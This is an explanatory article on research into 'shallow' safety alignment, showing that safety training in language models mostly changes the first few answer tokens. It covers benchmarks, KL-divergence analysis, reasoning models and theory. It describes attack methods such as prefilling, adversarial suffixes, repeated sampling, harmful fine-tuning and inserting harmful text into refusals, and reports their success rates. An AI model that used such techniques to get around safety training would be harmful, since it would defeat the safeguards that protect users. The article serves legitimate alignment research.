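# Shallow Safety Alignment: Princeton's Explanation of Why Safety Training Breaks, and Its Tests of Proposed Fixes

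## What is safety training, and what did the Princeton group ask about it?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or writing malware. Developers do it after the model has learned to predict text and before they release it to the public. Safety training breaks rather easily, and a group at Princeton University set out to find why. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer. They named this weakness *shallow safety alignment* and traced several kinds of attack to it. The group also asked which harmless training examples weaken a model's safety, and whether two safeguards withstand tampering as their designers claim.

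### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given a request, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end. So every token in an answer depends on the request and on all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is a product:

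$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and $\pi$ is the model. Suppose a model is given a harmful request, and it assigns "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after "I". The answer then opens with "I cannot" 72% of the time. The rest of a refusal will very probably follow, since text with that opening normally continues that way. Researchers call these opening words a *refusal prefix*. The probabilities of the next tokens are quite different after an opening like "Sure, here is".

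The way the program picks matters too. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting known as temperature makes that draw more or less adventurous. With a random draw, the model in the example opens some other way in 28% of attempts. Ask it ten times and the chance of at least one such answer is 96%. (The numbers are invented, and a well-trained model refuses far more reliably, but the arithmetic is the same.)

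### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token. A base model has no particular tendency to refuse a harmful question and continues it the way similar text tends to continue. Developers then apply *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. For safety, they usually combine two methods.

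In supervised fine-tuning, people train a model on requests paired with good answers, and for harmful requests the good answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of each token in the good answer, given the request and the tokens before it. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the answer. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise the probability of the answer tokens that the model rates least likely, which matters a good deal when someone later tries to undo the training.

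Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns from those choices to score answers, and the language model trains on its own answers to get higher scores. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

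Safety training produces an *aligned model*. Qi and colleagues gave a set of harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the aligned version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

### Counting harmful answers

Those percentages depend on a test set and a judge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built the test set, HEx-PHI, from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies for their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. It has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice. Each instruction therefore counts for about 0.3 percentage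 points, and financial advice counts as much as physical harm. The set also leaves out three uses that OpenAI's policy restricted (unlicensed legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions) because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests anyway. A model can therefore score zero on HEx-PHI and still do things that its maker's policy forbids.

Marking hundreds of answers by hand for every model tested would take too long, so OpenAI's GPT-4 does it. It receives the usage policy, the instruction, the answer and a rubric, and returns a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the model declined or changed the subject, and a 5 means that it did exactly what the user wanted. The *harmfulness rate* is the share of instructions whose answers score 5. An answer that scores 4 does not count, even though by the rubric it contains explicitly prohibited content. In the 2024 work,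 the group used "harmfulness rate" only for models that nobody was attacking, and called the share of harmful answers during an attack the *attack success rate*.

To check GPT-4's scoring, four of the 2023 paper's authors scored 400 answers from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's chat model of the time, and compared their scores with GPT-4's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.54, which is only moderate. When they reduced the scale to harmful or harmless, with the line at a score of 3, it rose to 0.79. That is reassuring, but the harmfulness rate that the papers report counts only answers scored 5, so the 0.79 does not quite validate it.

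The older alternative is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This can go wrong in both directions. One model, told to promote a betting system that "guarantees" wins, wrote a post about responsible gambling instead, and the keyword search counted it as harmful. The search counted other answers as refusals because they contained the word "illegal", even though they gave the harmful content. For the same fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword search gave an attack success rate of 44.6% and the GPT-4 judge gave 31.8%.

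Rates from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even among the Princeton papers. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used 520 instructions from another collection, AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a rubric that lowers the scores of vague or repetitive answers.

### Comparing two models token by token

An attack success rate registers that a model's behaviour has changed. To find out where in the answer it changed, the Princeton group compared the probabilities of two models at each token position, using the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

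$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

In a toy example, the aligned model $P$ and the base model $Q$ can start an answer to a harmful request with only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15. If both models start with "Sure", the second token is either "here" or "but". The aligned model gives these 0.85 and 0.15, and the base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the divergence is about 0.012, nearly a hundred times smaller. In this example, almost all of the effect of safety training is on the first token, and the two models behave nearly alike once an answer starts with "Sure".

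The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the models gives a value of 1.36 at the first position. It also doesn't show whether further training made a model safer or less safe. A model whose further training made it open with "Sure" 99 times in 100 would diverge from the base model by 0.18, even though it would be less safe. Qi and colleagues make this point in the 2025 conference version of their paper, and for that reason they test a model under attack before they call it safer.

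### The puzzle

By the end of 2023, researchers knew several ways to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests, and the methods seemed to have little in common. An attacker could append an adversarial suffix, a string of text found by automated search, to the request, or change the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, and ask repeatedly. In *prefilling*, the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. An attacker who could train the model further could also fine-tune it on a few harmful examples.

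Fine-tuning produced the oddest results. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. When they instead trained for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the aligned Llama-2-7B.

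The 2023 paper guessed that training on ordinary instructions weakens safety either because the model forgets its earlier training as it learns new material, or because training for helpfulness pulls against training for harmlessness. Neither guess explains how ten examples could undo most of the effect of safety training that had used thousands or even millions. The 2023 paper concluded from this disparity that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". The 2024 paper defined "surface" as the first few tokens of the answer. It proposed that this shallowness was what the attacks had in common, but said that it did not explain every vulnerability.

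### The papers and the people

Three papers followed in 2024. In April, He and colleagues asked which examples in the harmless data damage a model's safety training. The paper on the first tokens came out in June. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), first appeared in December. It deals with *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and change, and reports that small changes to the test set-up can make two tamper-resistant safeguards fail.

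Peter Henderson, a computer scientist who also teaches international affairs, is an author of all four papers, including the one from 2023. Xiangyu Qi is first author of three, and Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, co-wrote the same three. According to O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, an article on Princeton's website, Mittal and Henderson jointly led the work on the first tokens, and by May 2025 Qi had moved to OpenAI to work on AI safety. The first-tokens paper has eight authors, three of whom, Xiao Ma, Subhrajit Roy and Ahmad Beirami, were at Google DeepMind. The December paper's authors include Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr from Google, and Yangsibo Huang, who had posts at both Google and Princeton. The Princeton authors ran all of its tests on Llama models, according to a note in the paper.

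Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, provided computing for the June paper. OpenAI supported Qi and Panda through a grant programme for alignment research, and Mittal and Henderson had grants from Princeton's engineering school and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2025 the paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in machine learning. The committee started from 36 candidates that had exceptional reviews or a recommendation from area chairs (ICLR, 2025).

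All three 2024 papers tested small models from 2023 and 2024. The June paper uses the base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, each with seven billion weights. The other two add Llama-2 with thirteen billion weights and Llama-3 with eight billion. Only the 2023 paper tested a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Frontier models of 2026 are far more capable, and their makers have had two years to react, so the percentages describe only the models the group tested. Researchers still study the question, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) starts from the first-token finding and measures token by token how deep its own training method reaches.

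## How was it shown that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens?

Qi and colleagues based the claim on two measurements of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, whose safety training they judged closest to that of the leading commercial models. First, they started a base model's answer with the opening words of a refusal and counted how often it still gave a harmful answer. Second, they compared each aligned model with its base model, token by token, over harmful answers that a different model had written.

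### The opening words of a refusal

Aligned models refuse in a very uniform way. On the HEx-PHI instructions, aligned Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and aligned Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To see how much depends on these openings, Qi and colleagues went back to the base models. They wrote a refusal prefix at the start of each answer, let the base model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result. These are the harmfulness rates:

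| Opening written for the model | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest prefix, base Llama gave about seven harmful answers out of 330, down from about 226. The aligned models gave none with any of these prefixes. Qi and colleagues point out that a base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. The longer prefixes probably work better because they can be continued in fewer ways. "I cannot" can still become "I cannot recommend this enough", but a continuation like that is much less likely after "I apologize, but I cannot".

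The same numbers show roughly how much of an aligned model's safety its usual opening can account for. Aligned Gemma nearly always starts with "I am unable". Those three words lower base Gemma's rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 3.9%, and full safety training lowers it to 2.1%, so the words reproduce about 98% of the reduction. Llama's usual openings account for less. "I cannot" and "I apologize" lower the base model's rate to 16.4% and 14.4%, while safety training lowers it to zero, so they reproduce 76% and 79% of the reduction. The rest must come from later in the answer, though perhaps not much later, since adding the single word "fulfill" to "I cannot" lowers the rate to 5.4%. Qi and colleagues overstated this a little in the June 2024 version of their paper, where they wrote that "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. They dropped that sentence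 from the 2025 version.

Some of the fall in harmfulness may also come from the way the test works. The judge looks for harmful content, so a base model that opens with "I apologize, but I cannot" and then drifts into nonsense counts as safe. Qi and colleagues also sampled each token only from the most probable candidates that together hold 60% of the probability (top-p sampling). This favors predictable text, and once a response has begun with a refusal, more refusal is highly predictable. With a looser setting, the base models would probably have strayed from the refusal more often.

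Even so, the test shows that safety training could take an easy shortcut. It could make a base model look nearly as safe as an aligned one just by raising the probability of a few opening tokens. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves each later token with a probability of 1 once the earlier ones are in place. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so it is also 0, and the model passes any ordinary safety test. But anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest of the answer. Experiments on base models can't show whether real safety training works this way.

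### Token by token through a harmful answer

Aligned models almost never write harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues needed another source of them to study the tokens beyond the first few. They used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then had that model write a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They called the resulting pairs of instructions and answers Harmful HEx-PHI.

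For each pair they fed the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the prepared answer to both the aligned model and its base model. Each model then gave its probabilities for token $k$, and they computed the KL divergence between the two:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The dot means the comparison covers every token in the vocabulary, not just the one GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote next. Both models are given the same text at every position, so a difference at the thirtieth token can't come from the models having generated different third tokens.

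In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence is much higher over the first few tokens than it is later on. Qi and colleagues concluded that current aligned models probably do exploit the shortcut, and that most of the KL "budget" for safety goes to the first few tokens. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with, so the total divergence is somewhat like a limited budget, and one can ask which tokens training used it on.

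### How much the curve can prove

The budget picture is exact under one condition. The divergence between two models over whole answers equals the sum of the per-token divergences, as long as one averages over answers that the aligned model itself writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y_{<k}\sim\pi_{\text{aligned}}}\left[D_k\right]$$

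Harmful HEx-PHI doesn't meet the condition, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its answers. Aligned Llama would almost never generate the first twenty tokens of such an answer itself, so the divergence at that point adds almost nothing to the actual total. Strictly speaking, then, the curve doesn't show how the total divergence is distributed across tokens.

The curve does support the narrower claim that matters to an attacker, which is that an aligned model placed in the middle of a harmful answer predicts the next token much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by letting the aligned models continue such answers. As the given part got longer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over half. The curve is weak evidence about the model's own answers. One refusal they quote from aligned Llama is 325 tokens long, and the measurement bears on only the first token,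 the only position with no earlier answer text. Finding out whether safety training also reshaped the other 324 would require running the same comparison over the aligned model's own refusals and its ordinary answers.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formally defines shallow alignment in a way that helps distinguish these claims. Under its definition, the model must be well aligned over the first few tokens, and training must have left it close to the base model at later ones. The curve tests only the second requirement, and only on one kind of text.

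Two models might also agree late in an answer because the text has become predictable. Halfway through a sentence or a word, any competent model will predict roughly the same next token. The start of an answer has the most freedom, so we should expect some of the divergence to be concentrated there whatever the training did. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a way to check this. It compares versions of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same model under a safety prompt, over the first 512 positions of an answer. For each common token, it calculates the average divergence at the positions where that token appears and attributes the remainder to the token itself. The same split on the Llama-2 and Gemma pairs would show how much of the early peak comes from position and how much from the kinds of words that open an answer.

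A swap experiment would be more direct than either. The aligned model would write the first five tokens and the base model would finish the answer, then they would switch roles. If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, the answers that the aligned model starts should be nearly as safe as the ones it writes in full. The refusal-prefix test is a crude version of the first half of this experiment, because it uses a fixed opening instead of the one the aligned model would have written.

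Low divergence at a late position also doesn't reveal what is happening inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer could trigger a refusal at any depth. The model's internal state at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless text very cleanly, and the separation got stronger as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. So an aligned model can carry a good deal of information about harm late in an answer while its next-token probabilities hardly reflect it. "Shallow" is a fair description of the model's output probabilities, but not of everything it has learned.

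### Who saw it earlier

Qi and colleagues credit several groups with noticing earlier that fine-tuning acts mostly at the start of a text. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mainly changes the format a model uses to interact with its users. Xiao Zhang and Ji Wu found that a model learns the topic and style of its fine-tuning data primarily at the beginning of a text. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues found that the differences between aligned models and their base models on general requests faded as the answers got longer. They therefore asked whether fine-tuning was necessary, since a few examples in the prompt might do the same job. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect and used it to design an attack.

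The 2024 paper added the connection with safety. It measured the effect on harmful requests and used it to explain several attacks and design remedies. But the older findings make the safety interpretation harder to defend. If the difference between aligned and base models also fades on harmless text, then post-training in general produces a falling curve. Aligned models have also learned to be polite, use lists and greet requests with enthusiasm, and a comparison with the base model picks up these habits along with the refusals. Some of what Qi and colleagues called the budget "for the safety alignment" may therefore reflect changes in style. A control with harmless instructions and answers would help separate these changes from the effects of safety training.

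### Newer models that answer directly

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B with HEx-PHI instructions. The divergence was about 1.8 at the early positions and fell to about 0.5 later, so the same pattern appears in a model a generation newer.

However, the budget metaphor doesn't fit these numbers well. If the first five tokens of a hundred-token answer each have a divergence of 1.8 and the other 95 each have 0.5, the first five add up to 9 and the rest to 47.5. Each early token has changed more than three times as much as each later one, but most of the total is in the later tokens because there are so many of them. "Most of the budget" would be literally true only if the later tokens' divergence were close to zero, and for this model it isn't.

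Bach and colleagues also ran something close to the missing control. At each position they counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, which they call base-favoured tokens. With harmful requests there were about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards. With ordinary instructions there were about 30 and 25. The count is higher for harmful requests throughout, so safety does leave its own mark, but it declines in both cases. The most frequent of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, which fits the suspicion that much of the difference is style. (For this count they paired the Llama-3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama-3, an earlier release, so some of the gap may come from the two base models.)

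They then intervened at the later positions. As the aligned model generated text, they lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to how much higher the base model scored it. The divergence rose to about 10 at the start and stayed at 6 or above. With four tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the intervention cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on nine other benchmarks hardly changed, except for a 4.7-point drop on ToxiGen. This is better evidence than a divergence curve because it shows that changing the later probabilities changes the behaviour. But the method requires running two models at once, which takes a lot of compute.

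*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* isolates the effect of safety data more cleanly. It starts with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety behaviour has been removed, then restores that behaviour by direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the resulting changes come from safety data alone. Its main measure of training progress is the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. Unlike KL divergence, this margin shows whether a model has moved toward safe answers or away from them. When the researchers sorted the pairs from easy to hard and trained in stages, updating the reference model between stages, the margin was about 2.5 times as large as under standard training. The margin covers whole answers, so it can't show where in an answer the change occurs, but the researchers also report that the staged method extends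 safety alignment beyond the first few tokens. If so, the depth of alignment depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

By contrast, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, found a divergence that doesn't fall at later positions. Their method involves no training. It uses a reward model to revise a complete draft answer in repeated small steps, working on all positions at once. For one harmful request, the divergence between the draft and the revised answer was around 5 at most positions and close to 8 near the end. Because this result covers only one request and compares a model's revised answer with its own draft, it doesn't show what safety training normally does. It does suggest that the concentration at the start comes from how developers train models and isn't an inevitable result of how language works.

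### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal prefix like "I cannot" may not appear until hundreds or thousands of tokens in. The decision to refuse could come before the reasoning, during it, or when the answer starts. Most of the work on when that decision happens uses methods other than the KL curve.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open-weight models: two that DeepSeek produced by distillation (training a small model on a larger model's output), Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and then five answers for each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains did. If the model had decided whether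 to refuse before it began to reason, the choice of chain would have made no difference.

Next they looked for the point in the reasoning at which the outcome becomes fixed. For each model, they picked 32 prompts on which the reasoning clearly decided the result, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and let the model finish ten times from each cut. They report results for two models. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 1 is full compliance. This looks very much like shallow safety alignment, but at the start of the reasoning rather than the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained it to reason explicitly about safety policies, while no safety training is on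 record for the distilled DeepSeek models.

A Princeton group was less hopeful about reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using only its internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the two correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text of that first token did little better than chance.

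That second result is a reason for caution in reading the KL curve. At the first token, the decision to refuse or comply is already largely in place in the model's internal state, but the token itself barely reflects it. A token-by-token comparison of probabilities could therefore show little difference at that position.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, at 20% of its length and at later points, and sampled eight answers from each cut. Even at 20%, the eight answers nearly always agreed. Switching the reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. These results look at odds with Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results, but Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts where the chain of thought mattered, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of which were presumably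 easy to decide. A fifth of a long chain of thought can be hundreds of tokens, so the outcome settles early but not necessarily in the first few tokens.

In some reasoning models, the weak point is at the end of the reasoning rather than in the first few tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly aligned models, the internal signal for refusal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply over the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning before the answer begins. Such a model detects the harmful request for most of its reasoning but still complies.

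Two studies from 2026 compute per-token KL divergence for models that assess a request before answering it, which the researchers trained with their own new safety methods. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades as the two versions converge. It is therefore concentrated around the decision rather than at the first token of the answer, and afterward the models behave alike, much as Llama-2 and its base model do after the opening. When the same study compares either version with the base model, the gap is large from the first position and never closes, because the base model starts answering at once. The choice of comparison model can therefore completely change the shape of the curve, which matters when interpreting the 2024 result.

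In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. The general data are a control that the 2024 experiment lacked, and they make it more likely that the sustained divergence comes from safety training. The curve alone does not show the direction of the divergence.

This evidence doesn't cover the largest models. Yamaguchi et al. and Ri et al. mainly studied models with up to about 20 billion weights. The KL comparison requires the output probabilities of both an aligned model and its base model. For the leading commercial models, only the developers have both, so only they can run it.

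## Why does training leave the later tokens almost unchanged?

Safety training can make a whole harmful answer improbable by changing only its first token, as in the Princeton group's extreme case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model given a harmful request opens with "Sure" 70% of the time and goes on to a harmful answer in 99% of those cases. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.7 × 0.99, or 0.693. Training can reduce this to about 0.001 by cutting the chance of "Sure" to 0.001 and leaving the later tokens unchanged. It can also do so by leaving the chance of "Sure" at 0.7 and teaching the model to switch to a refusal after "Sure" in all but 0.14% of cases. Both models get about the same score on an ordinary safety test. But if someone supplies the word "Sure", the first model gives a harmful answer 99% of the time, and the second does so about once in 700 attempts.

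The arithmetic shows that a shallow solution is possible, but not why training would find it. Part of the reason is how training changes probabilities. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training works by gradient descent. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each adjustable number, and each training step moves every number in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger moves for the numbers that affect the loss more.

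In this version of the toy model, gradient descent lowers the probability of a harmful answer by adjusting one logit for the opening and one for what follows "Sure". By the time the probability of "Sure" has fallen from 0.7 to 0.001, the probability of a harmful continuation has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.989. If that second probability starts at 0.9 instead, it ends at 0.51. A probability near 0.99 barely changes when its logit changes slightly, and the continuation has less effect on the probability of a harmful answer as "Sure" becomes rare. Training is shallow in this example only because the continuation was almost certain to be harmful at the start.

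### What the examples and the rewards leave out

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training does not account for how deep the alignment should go. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses, so the training set has no examples of what to do after a bad start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model on its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful answers to penalise. A toy model that says "Sure" once in a thousand attempts gives about ten such answers in 10,000 samples, while one that says it once in a million will probably give none.

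This was a short explanation after the fact, and Qi and colleagues did not test the two halves separately. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula that makes the reinforcement learning half precise. They define $S$ as the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and work out how much $S$ changes when the next-token probabilities change a little:

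$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l}\sum_{y_{<l}} \pi(y_{<l}\mid x)\sum_i q^{+}(i)\,\Delta\pi(i \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $y_{<l}$ is any text that could come before position $l$ in the answer, $\Delta\pi$ is the change in the probability of token $i$ after that text, and $q^{+}(i)$ is the chance that the answer turns out aligned if it continues with $i$. Each change affects $S$ in proportion to the chance that the model writes the text before it. Suppose training makes the toy model back out after "Sure" 51% of the time instead of 1%. If the model still writes "Sure" 70% of the time, $S$ rises by 0.35. If it writes "Sure" once in a thousand attempts, the same change raises $S$ by only 0.0005, which is 700 times less.

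The formula gives little weight to text that the model rarely writes, such as a harmful answer, whether it is three tokens long or three hundred. Huang and colleagues take it to mean that early tokens matter more, because a short opening is more probable than a long one, but that isn't quite right. Any particular long text is improbable, but there are very many of them, and at every position the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. Late positions as a whole therefore carry as much weight as early ones.

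Direct preference optimization fits the Princeton account less neatly. Its training pairs include a rejected answer in full, so harmful text appears at every position. However, the loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, and reducing the probability of the opening tokens lowers it just as effectively as reducing the probability of later ones. All the gradients also share a factor, $\sigma(-\beta k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $k$ is how much the log-probability gap between the refusal and the harmful answer has widened since training began, and $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. The factor starts at 0.5. If the toy model changes only its opening, from 70% "Sure" to 0.1%, $k$ reaches about 7.8. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is then 0.0004 and training has practically stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.32, so training continues to push down the later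 harmful tokens substantially. The depth of the change may therefore depend on $\beta$ as well as on the data.

### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* starts from the tendency of a language model to carry on with whatever it has begun. A base model has *autoregressive consistency* on a set of texts if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it gives every next token in those texts a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

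$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The theory assumes that this holds for the answers in the safety training data, both refusals and harmful answers. The argument then has four steps.

1. Let $A_t$ be the matrix that records how much each next-token probability at position $t$ changes when each logit changes. If one token already has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the squared size of this matrix is below $2\epsilon$. (Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)
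2. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the logits respond to the weights with a strength of at most $C$, the gradient of the late next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, all the positions after $t_c$ in an answer of length $T$ together contribute at most $(T-t_c)\,C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient of the loss. A similar bound holds for direct preference optimization, counting both the refusal and the rejected answer.
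4. A small gradient produces a small change, so the late tokens are still nearly certain after a training step, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. The next gradient is therefore small too. After $K$ steps, the late next-token probabilities differ from the base model's by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon_2$ fixed beforehand.

The last step needs further assumptions. The second derivative of the probabilities must be at most $B$, the gradient of the loss must be at most $G$, and the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step, must satisfy

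$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\epsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}, \qquad \alpha = \max\{C/\sqrt{2},\ \sqrt{B/2}\}$$

This condition limits how far the weights can move in total, so it can also limit changes at the early positions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$, if the early positions respond to the weights no more strongly than the late ones, no early probability can change by more than about 0.23. That is far too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that always refuses. The theorem can therefore explain real safety training only if the early positions respond much more strongly than the late ones, but it assumes nothing about the early positions.

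The consistency assumption also fails in its strict form. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions from the Princeton group's published data, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. The researchers claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound in step 1 becomes 1. The squared size of $A_t$ is always below 1, so the bound adds no constraint.

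An average probability of 0.5 probably mixes tokens that are almost certain, such as the last word of a stock phrase, with others where the answer could go several ways. Training has plenty of room to change the second kind. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 add 69 to the total loss, while an opening token that the base model rates at 0.05 adds 3. The theory is still right that the opening gets the strongest push per token, but these measurements don't show that late tokens contribute a negligible share of the total.

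### Harmful text inside a refusal

If a model tends to continue what it has begun, a harmful passage should have much the same effect wherever it appears in an answer. To test this, the researchers cut refusals off at a random point, inserted the start of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. On the HEx-PHI benchmark, aligned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful answer more than 75% of the time, and even ten inserted tokens were often enough. The preceding refusal gave essentially no protection. In a version of Llama-2 with some extra training on ordinary refusals, inserting 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal succeeded in 76.6% of cases, compared with 75.3% when they were placed at the start of the answer.

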